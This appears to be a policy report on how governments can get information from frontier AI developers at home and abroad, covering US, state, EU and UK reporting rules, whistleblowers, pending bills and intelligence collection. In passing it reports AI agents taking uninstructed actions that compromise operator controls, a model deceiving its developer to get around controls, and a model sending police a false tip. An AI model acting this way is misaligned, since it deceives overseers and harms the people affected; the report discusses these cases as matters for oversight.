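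A company that helps to rank the questions can push down those that might lead to restrictions on its products and push up those that would hurt a competitor. A developer with strong security might want the government to examine how well every company protects its model weights, while one with weak security might argue that foreign computing power is more urgent. Either could be right, so officials cannot dismiss an argument just because the company making it would benefit.

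Excluding companies would make the list of questions worse. They know about dangers that officials have not thought of, and some of the policies they support would increase scrutiny of them. For example, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The company may prefer a well-funded testing centre to a regulator with power to punish it, but more money would also help CAISI test OpenAI's models.

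A reasonable compromise is to let companies suggest questions and comment on two of the numbers in the formula, the chance of getting an answer and the cost. Officials would estimate the loss and the effect on the decision themselves. Companies will be tempted to exaggerate the cost of questions they dislike. If one developer says that a report would take its engineers six months and another produces a comparable one in two weeks, officials have reason to doubt the first estimate.

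Companies' own testing also affects which questions the government should rank highly. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted the use of independent evaluation firms, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the Associated Press report what role that leaves for government testing. Evaluators whom a company invites can save officials some work. But the company can limit their access or end the arrangement, and they usually cannot use classified intelligence or compare one firm's secret records with another's. Government testers should prioritize questions that require such intelligence or comparisons, and any question that a company has stopped the evaluators it invited from answering.

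## Getting answers from developers at home

Foreign-intelligence agencies have the tools to uncover a company's secrets, but American law largely stops them from using those tools on American companies. To get answers from an American developer, officials therefore depend on statutes that require it to answer, contracts that make answers a condition of payment, or the developer's consent.

### Why the government cannot simply spy on its own companies

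The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, gave the agency no police or subpoena powers and no role in internal security. The Church Committee found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for decades anyway. Between 1953 and 1973, the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters inside the United States. In 1967 it began Operation CHAOS, a search for foreign influence on the movement against the Vietnam War. It found little such influence but compiled files on about 7,200 Americans.

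The NSA's Operation SHAMROCK is the closest precedent for getting information from AI developers, because it relied on companies' cooperation. For about 30 years, until 1975, three telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. In the operation's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies agreed to this without their customers' knowledge. AI developers hold more revealing material, such as people's conversations with a model about their health, so a developer's agreement to share information with the government shouldn't extend to its users' data.

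Congress and the White House later tightened the rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires an agency to get a court order before intercepting communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The agency must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. President Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981 treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person unless a foreign government directs and controls it. The order bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

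Section 702 of the surveillance act let agencies intercept foreigners' communications abroad without individual court orders, but agencies could not use it to reach a known person in the United States. An analyst could not, for example, target a chip supplier in Taiwan to read OpenAI's replies. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but they expected surveillance to continue under existing certifications until March 2027.

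The FBI can investigate a developer's employee whom it suspects of spying, but that doesn't give it general authority to find out how much of the company's research is done by AI systems. Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect information with consent, so the NSA can lawfully test a model that a developer provides voluntarily.

Civilian inspectors need legal authority too. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant to search a business whose owner had turned them away. They could get one without evidence of a violation if they showed that they had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan. A law on AI inspections could use the same arrangement.

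### The 2023 reporting rule and the 2026 order

The federal government briefly had a way to compel answers from developers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government gather information about industries important to defence. Companies were to report their training plans, how they protected their models, who held the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

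In September 2024 the department proposed turning this into a quarterly report covering the next six months and giving companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. It expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds. The maximum penalty under the Act for deliberately failing to comply was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts. The department had not yet finalized its rule, which would have required developers to report the size, location and date of their next large training run. No American law now requires them to report this information.

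The order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary procedure instead. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can offer the 30 days of early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The order sets no penalty for declining.

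Secret tests help because a developer can't train its model to pass a test it has never seen. But the order's tests cover only hacking. A model that made it much easier to build a biological weapon would not become a covered model if it was bad at hacking. The 30 days also apply only if the developer plans to share the model, so they would never apply to a powerful model that a developer kept for its own researchers.

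*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had given developers a draft of the detailed framework by late July. On 9 September a coalition urged the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials can reasonably keep the test questions secret, but publishing the rules on access would let Congress see what the government had asked for.

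Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form". Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Developers now know that the government has other ways to pressure a company that declines to take part.

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that cover incidents. Hoefer explains that they define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The agencies do not treat an event as primarily a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. They also want companies to report near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one. They ask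 companies to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and to work out the cause before restarting a system.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue over $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and review it every year. The framework must cover protections for unreleased model weights, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of its capabilities and risk assessments.

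The California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial intelligence models* also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. But the duty covers only assessments the developer has made, so officials receive a summary of the developer's conclusions rather than answers to their own questions.

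Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the codified text, available from Counsel Stack, the report must include the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

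The statute's definition of an incident is narrow. Developers have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights, the company might not have to report the theft to California unless someone was hurt or killed as a result.

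California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to report or to follow its own framework. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $1 million about every 15 minutes.

The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and may have few people who can judge a report about an AI model. But the state may share incident reports with the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. CAISI could therefore ask California for these reports without waiting for Congress.

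New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act resembles California's law in many respects, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a statement of who they are and who owns them, and pay a share of the office's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

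The New York office can make rules, which California gave its emergency office little power to do. It could perhaps use them to specify what a useful incident report contains. The office is also part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers, and so has more experience demanding information from powerful companies.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, adds a requirement that developers with revenue above $500 million hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. The maximum fines match New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and audit duties start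 a year later. A compliance audit can establish whether a company followed its procedures, but not whether they would stop a dangerous model.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act applies to American developers that sell in Europe. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its training ends.

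Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. An official who has already written down the decision her question is meant to inform would find such a request easy to draft. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code.

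Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can fine them for giving false answers or refusing access, as well as for breaching their main duties. For the developer with revenue of $36.5 billion, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

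Developers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. It sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds companies that do not sign, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

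The AI Act is less useful for monitoring internal deployment. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's preamble also says that a model used purely for internal processes need not count as on the market if those processes are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model it uses only to design its successor fits that description. Once the successor goes on sale, the Commission can ask how the developer made it, but by then the work officials wanted to know about is finished.

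Britain has no law requiring developers to answer the AI Security Institute's questions or submit models to it. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the institute that access. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The partnership agreements the institute has since signed with developers are not legally binding and set no penalties.

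The institute can offer companies free, expert testing, and their engineers may be more willing to describe problems because it cannot punish the companies. But if a developer stops cooperating, the institute can only look for answers elsewhere or ask ministers to legislate.

### People inside the company

Companies can also let outsiders observe their work directly. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

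METR's assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating is an early example of what such access can achieve, and Anthropic's heavy redactions show the limits of that access. A developer could agree at the outset to let government testers read the full assessment. Otherwise, the developer sees the findings first and then decides which parts the government can use.

Government employees would have a clearer duty to report what they learn, but they could still overlook problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio during the years when leaking acid was eating into the reactor's lid. In March 2002, workers discovered that the acid had gone through about six inches of steel and left only a thin lining to hold the pressure. An inspector at an AI developer could similarly attend the right meetings and miss a serious fault in a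 system that everybody assumed was working.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on auditors. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

Auditors who depend on a company for income may hesitate to criticise it. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned more in 2000 from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. A government could reduce this conflict of interest in AI audits by choosing the auditor while the developer pays. It would also need the right to read the full audit, since a report that only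 the company's board sees does not help officials answer their questions.

Employees can report what their employer leaves out, but ordinary whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying those laws did not help them, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

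California's law partly fixes this. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A data-centre technician who noticed a model running on chips it should not have been on would probably have to rely on weaker laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois will also protect employees who raise safety concerns. New York dropped its planned protections from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

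### What the channels leave out

The table matches these channels to the seven kinds of question a government might ask. It includes the New York and Illinois laws even though they had not taken effect by December 2026. The last column lists information that no channel requires a developer to give any of these governments. Whistleblowers might reveal any of it, but no government can rely on them to do so.

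| Kind of question | US federal schemes (voluntary) | State laws | EU AI Act and code | UK agreements and embedded evaluators (voluntary) | What no channel requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Tests before wider release, chiefly of hacking | Published summaries for released models | Test results for models on sale in Europe | Tests before release | Tests of a model that the company keeps to itself |
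| AI research automation | Nothing specific | Only what the company assesses as a catastrophic risk | What a model can do, more than how the company uses it | Whatever the company allows | The share of research that AI does without a human check |
| Computing power | Nothing | Nothing | Amount used to train each model | Whatever the company allows | Total chips, and how the company divides their use |
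| Internal deployment | Nothing specific | Summaries of risk assessments | Little until a model goes on sale | Whatever the company allows | Prompt notice that staff are using a stronger model |
| Security | A say in choosing trusted partners | Published protections; thefts that injure someone | Protections; thefts of weights within five days | Tests of safeguards | Names of outside organisations using restricted models |
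| Incidents | Incidents and near-misses, if a company reports them | Serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California | Serious incidents, within two to 15 days | Whatever the company shares | Near-misses that lead to no serious incident |
| Plans and internal controls | Models nearly ready for trusted partners | Published safety frameworks | Safety frameworks; notice of large models | Models due for testing | Training runs and releases planned for the next six months |

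The largest gaps concern computing power and AI research automation. A developer could double the share of its chips that run automated AI researchers without having to tell any of these governments. An embedded evaluator might notice, but only at a company that had invited one. The EU comes closest to requiring an answer, because the Commission can ask follow-up questions about a model on the market. But those questions must relate to the company's duties under the Act, and American officials have no right to see the replies.

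### Bills that would fill some of the gaps

Several bills in Congress would have required more. All of them expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the broadest of these bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing risk assessments from the largest developers. A new Commerce official would license the organisations that assess companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Licensing would give assessors a reason to worry about their reputation with the government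 as well as with their clients.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a developer's work on a model, including internal use, if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

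By 1 December Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had helped write the bill, was reworking it and might proceed without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her version would override only less strict state laws. According to Trahan's office, the original bill would have replaced the California, New York and Illinois laws.

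The AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower but better suited to getting the missing answers. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 25 June 2026, and published accounts record no later step. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary about dangerous capabilities and incidents. These include theft of model weights, even if no one is injured, and evidence that a model can speed up AI development on its own. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

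A third bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let CAISI ask developers for estimates of how much AI work they complete without human review, but would not require them to answer. Its sponsors say the government is "essentially flying blind" on how quickly companies are handing research over to AI. Taking part in the tests would also remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

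The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it without a formal vote in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect more people than California's law because it covers contractors and is not limited to risk specialists.

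Another bill, S. 5601, would get information through Pentagon contracts. Suppliers with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, and a large AI research budget behind their models, would have to report how they vet staff and protect model weights, and recertify this at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security. Two senators introduced the bill on 29 September, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that it went to the Armed Services Committee. The government can require more through a contract than a regulator could easily demand, but only from companies that want the work. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May 2026 agreements during a dispute over military use of its models, so a scheme based on those agreements would have missed one of the leading developers.

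Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump has dismissed developers' own calls for regulation. A short bill on incidents therefore seems more likely to become law than a complete system of audits and emergency powers.

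### Burden, candour and withdrawal

Companies object that reports take engineers away from their work. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that its quarterly survey would take companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among six developers, that is about 833 hours each, or a little under half of an employee's working year. The department had an interest in a low estimate, but even five times as much work would be a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

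Inconsistent rules may burden developers more than the amount of information they have to report. A developer that lost control of a model could have to report it to New York in three days, to California in 15 days and to the EU on another timetable, under a different legal definition each time. Governments could agree on one form and let the company send it to all of them by the earliest deadline. New York has left room for this because its office can accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

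Companies also choose what to look for, which is a harder problem. Suppose two developers each have 20 control failures in a year. One detects 80% of them and reports 16, while the other detects 20% and reports four. An official who counted reports would think the second company was four times as safe. Deadlines do not help with failures nobody has noticed. For instance, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. Officials could test detection by having an outside team stage harmless control failures and count how many the developer catches.

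Companies may also hold back what they do find. Hoefer points out that a candid report is useful to anyone suing or prosecuting the company, because it records what engineers knew and when. American aviation has a partial remedy. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others and removed their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A body with no power to punish could run a similar scheme for AI near-misses, while serious incidents would still go to a regulator.

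The same incentives could lead a company to stop cooperating altogether. Suppose a truthful answer has a 5% chance of leading to an 18-day suspension, the length of Fable 5's suspension, and each day costs the developer $100 million. The expected cost of answering is then $90 million, or 90 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The 5% and $100 million figures are invented. A company that lied to federal officials would also risk criminal charges, but where no law requires an answer, it can decline to give one.

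The events of 2026 do not show that developers generally stopped cooperating with the government. Officials' worries about Mythos 5 grew after Anthropic told them about the extra organisations it had let use the model, so its openness probably contributed to the restrictions. Yet Anthropic promised more cooperation when Commerce lifted them, and in October it reported its own model's visa applications to the government. It may have wanted to avoid antagonising an administration that was willing to switch off its products. A developer with less at stake in Washington might have chosen to disclose less, and nobody outside the companies can know how many problems they decided not to report.

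Governments can make it less risky for developers to be candid by saying in advance how they will respond. They might promise that a voluntary report will lead first to a joint test, and that officials will restrict a model immediately only if the danger is imminent. They could not promise to ignore a serious danger, and developers would not believe such a promise. A short list of compulsory questions for every large developer would also help, because a company that refused to share anything else would still have to answer them. The list could start with planned training runs, stolen weights and the share of research that AI does unchecked.

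## Getting answers about developers abroad

The US government can ask OpenAI about its next large training run. It can ask DeepSeek too, but no American law obliges the Chinese company to reply, and the company would probably face no penalty for a false answer. It might exaggerate its progress to impress investors, or understate its stock of chips because it obtained some of them illegally. Officials therefore have to rely on what a foreign developer sells, publishes, buys or cannot hide.

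Intelligence agencies also have to consider what the developer's own government knows. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so Beijing could probably obtain almost anything a Chinese developer knows, though it may not have asked. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese regulator may therefore know a good deal about a public chatbot but very little about a stronger model that only the company's researchers use. An American agency that managed to read the regulator's files would then learn little about the stronger model either.

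### How AI entered American intelligence priorities

In October 2024, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review the president's intelligence priorities and the NIPF, which ranks foreign-intelligence topics. They were to recommend ways to improve "identification and assessment of foreign intelligence threats to the United States AI ecosystem" and to related industries such as chip design. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) described collection on competitors' operations against the American AI sector as a top-tier priority.

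The review was about protecting American developers from spies. It did not cover how good foreign developers' own models were becoming, although the memorandum's classified annex on adversaries' use of AI may have covered part of this. The 90 days allowed for the review ended on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office.

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends that officials "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. It assigns the work to the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The plan names no leader, sets no deadline and mentions no decision that the intelligence should inform, so the recommendation is closer to a topic than a requirement. A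 separate chapter has CAISI lead evaluations meant to compare American and adversary models and assess the state of international competition. Two groups of officials could therefore each reasonably think they were responsible for finding out who was ahead.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) concentrates on serious threats over roughly the next year. AI is a major theme, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then director of ODNI, presented the assessment to senators in March. In her statement (ODNI, 2026), she called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. She named no Chinese developer and gave no estimate of the gap between the two countries. Agencies would keep such details secret, so the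 public version is a poor guide to what they know, but it does show that Congress had come to expect an answer about AI.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the committee sent to the full Senate on 20 May, devotes a title to AI. None of its sections orders agencies to collect intelligence on foreign developers as such, though the classified schedule that sets agencies' budgets may fund such collection. Section 701 would start a three-year pilot programme in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign threats with American AI companies, but only those that supply the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The programme would give some of these companies a regular way to receive warnings of theft.

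Section 709 comes closest to a requirement tied to a decision. At least 90 days before the Commerce Secretary licenses an export of advanced AI chips, chip-making equipment or American model weights, the Director of National Intelligence would have to give the president and Congress a written assessment of the risks. It would cover the buyer's links to China and Russia and how quickly the United States would notice if the technology leaked. The deadline and the decision-maker are clear, but the text applies to every such licence, however small the order. The analysts who know enough to write these assessments are probably the same ones who should be watching foreign developers, and a minimum order size would save much of their time.

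### What people missed about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within days its app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors now doubted that developers would need so many chips.

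Much of the story had been public for months. The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese media published admiring profiles of DeepSeek in 2023, the year it was founded, describing its ambition to build human-level AI and its new 1,950-square-metre office. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had written about the company several times. Hangzhou, its home city, offered developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing power. In May 2024 DeepSeek had set off a price war by selling access to an earlier model far below its rivals' prices. According to the technical report it published with V3, a month before Nvidia's shares fell, the final training run used 2,048 chips and cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

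The Cipher Brief reports that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised by DeepSeek. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also thought many policymakers had been caught off guard, even though open sources had commented on DeepSeek's importance months earlier. Neither account shows that the intelligence agencies themselves were surprised, because policymakers could have ignored a warning. The agencies' own reports are secret, but some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024.

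Some of the signs were also weaker than they look in hindsight. An office of 1,950 square metres has room for perhaps 200 people, and dozens of Chinese start-ups had flattering profiles and grand ambitions. Hangzhou's subsidy might have led an analyst to the right city but not to the right company. The prices and the technical report were better indicators because few other developers could have offered such prices or written such a report.

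Officials may have been asked the wrong question. A lack of collection was probably not the main problem, because the best evidence was free to download. The one published instruction from that period told officials to look for spies, and The Cipher Brief argues that most collection and analysis still went to traditional security threats. A more useful requirement in the autumn of 2024 would have been to find out whether a Chinese developer could match OpenAI's o1 model within six months, and how many chips it would need. The Commerce Department could have used the answer in its worldwide rule on chip exports, which it was then finishing and announced on 13 January 2025, a week before R1.

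Analysis was probably also at fault. Someone had to read the papers and explain that a company with far fewer chips than its American rivals might soon come close to them. The people best able to do this worked at American AI companies. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence officers need burdensome approvals to contact them because agencies treat such conversations as foreign-intelligence collection. But many of those companies were surprised too, so asking them might not have helped. An analyst could also have overestimated the company's achievement by taking $5.6 million as the full cost of a frontier model and concluding that export controls were useless.

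Asking a better question did not prevent a similar surprise later. In June 2026, officials said that foreign developers were catching up with Mythos faster than expected. By then, foreign frontier projects had been on the government's published list for 11 months. This suggests that forecasting was at least part of the problem, though the agencies' forecast may have been right until circumstances changed.

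### Matching questions to sources

Officials can get many answers without secret collection, which is expensive and risky. It makes sense to start with open or commercial sources and use spies and interception only for what remains.

| Question | Where to start | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How capable are the developer's released models? | Direct testing | Stronger models that the company keeps to itself |
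| What methods are its researchers using? | Papers, job advertisements and researchers' moves between companies | Work that the company has stopped publishing |
| How many advanced chips can it use? | Chipmakers' sales records and cloud companies' customer lists | Smuggled chips, and chips rented under another name |
| Where are the large data centres, and how much power do they use? | Satellite images, including infrared, and electricity records | What the chips are doing |
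| How much of its research do AI systems do? | Papers and public statements, then secret collection | Most of the answer |
| What do the company and its government plan to do? | Speeches, budgets and official plans, then secret collection | Private orders and changes of mind |

Direct testing is the most reliable of these sources. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American testers can run the models on government computers without telling anyone. If a model is available only through the company's service, testers have to send their questions to the company, which can see what the government is worried about. To limit this, testers could use ordinary-looking accounts and keep their most sensitive tests for models they can download.

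Papers and job advertisements help reveal a developer's methods. For instance, a company that advertises for specialists in running very large clusters probably expects to have such a cluster. But growing companies often advertise jobs they never fill, and a developer that knows foreign governments are reading its papers can stop publishing the useful ones.

Chip records are harder to interpret because developers can obtain computing power in many ways. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American developers have access to only about ten times as much as Chinese developers. An analyst who counted only the output of Chinese factories might therefore underestimate China's computing power by a factor of five or more. This figure is rough because it compares yearly production with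 a stock built up over time.

The institute attributes the difference to approved sales of American chips, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that were in Thailand and rented through the cloud. Satellite images of China would not have shown this. The institute wants the Commerce Department to have chipmakers track their customers, and to build a register of AI chips from that information. A register would show that the chips had gone to Thailand, but officials would still need the cloud company's records to find out who was using them.

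Satellite images can give an upper limit on how many chips one site can run. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts. A data centre with a 150-megawatt supply could then run at most 100,000 chips. Heat from the roof would indicate whether most of them were working, but not whether they were training a model or serving customers.

### Intentions and internal use

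Internal use is hard to observe because it leaves few traces outside the company. A domestic developer can count how much of its research is done by AI systems. Officials might infer something about a foreign developer's internal use from how quickly its models improve relative to its chips and staff. A sudden improvement could mean that AI systems had taken over much of the research, but it could equally come from a clever researcher or from distillation of an American model. The Institute for Progress cites an American industry estimate that stopping unauthorised distillation would add about seven months to the US lead, so distillation is a serious possibility.

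Intentions are harder still to establish, because the people concerned may not have decided. Officials can ask what a government is able to do and what it has started to prepare. They cannot learn whether Beijing will take over its leading AI developer until somebody in the government makes that decision, but they can already investigate whether it has given the company chips, installed officials at the company or restricted its researchers' travel. These signs can be ambiguous. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities might have been preparing to take control of the work, or they might only have feared that the researchers would reveal secrets or face arrest.

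A secret source inside the company could help with both questions, but one engineer knows only part of the work, and a source can lie or repeat gossip. Agencies also need time to recruit a source, as the CIA's clandestine service pointed out in the 1970s, so if officials expect to need an answer about internal deployment in 2028, they should put the question on the standing list now.

### Proposals for more collection, and the risks

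The Institute for Progress wants the CIA, NSA and FBI to devote more resources to collecting intelligence on Chinese AI regulators, company executives, leading researchers, developers' computer systems and chip companies. It proposes a joint organisation under a classified presidential order, with one leader, one building and shared computer systems. Analysts at several agencies would have access to all the raw intelligence on Chinese technology. Their main job would be to warn when Chinese AI poses an imminent danger, when someone is evading export controls, or when developers are breaking commitments on risk.

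A common leader could prevent the competing lists that troubled Colby. The proposal's warning tasks cover control of the models as well as their power, which matters because a Chinese developer that loses control of its agents could endanger Americans without anyone in China intending it. But wide access to raw reports would let one disloyal analyst steal far more. The new organisation would also compete for Chinese-speaking specialists with the China centre the CIA set up in 2021, unless it took over some of the centre's work.

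The institute also wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and what they use it for, with a possible agreement between governments in mind. Devices that monitor chip activity help only in data centres that inspectors know about, so somebody has to look for the others. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verifying such an agreement. If governments wanted a deal soon, they would have to rely heavily on their intelligence agencies, and each side would probably have to accept that the other was watching it.

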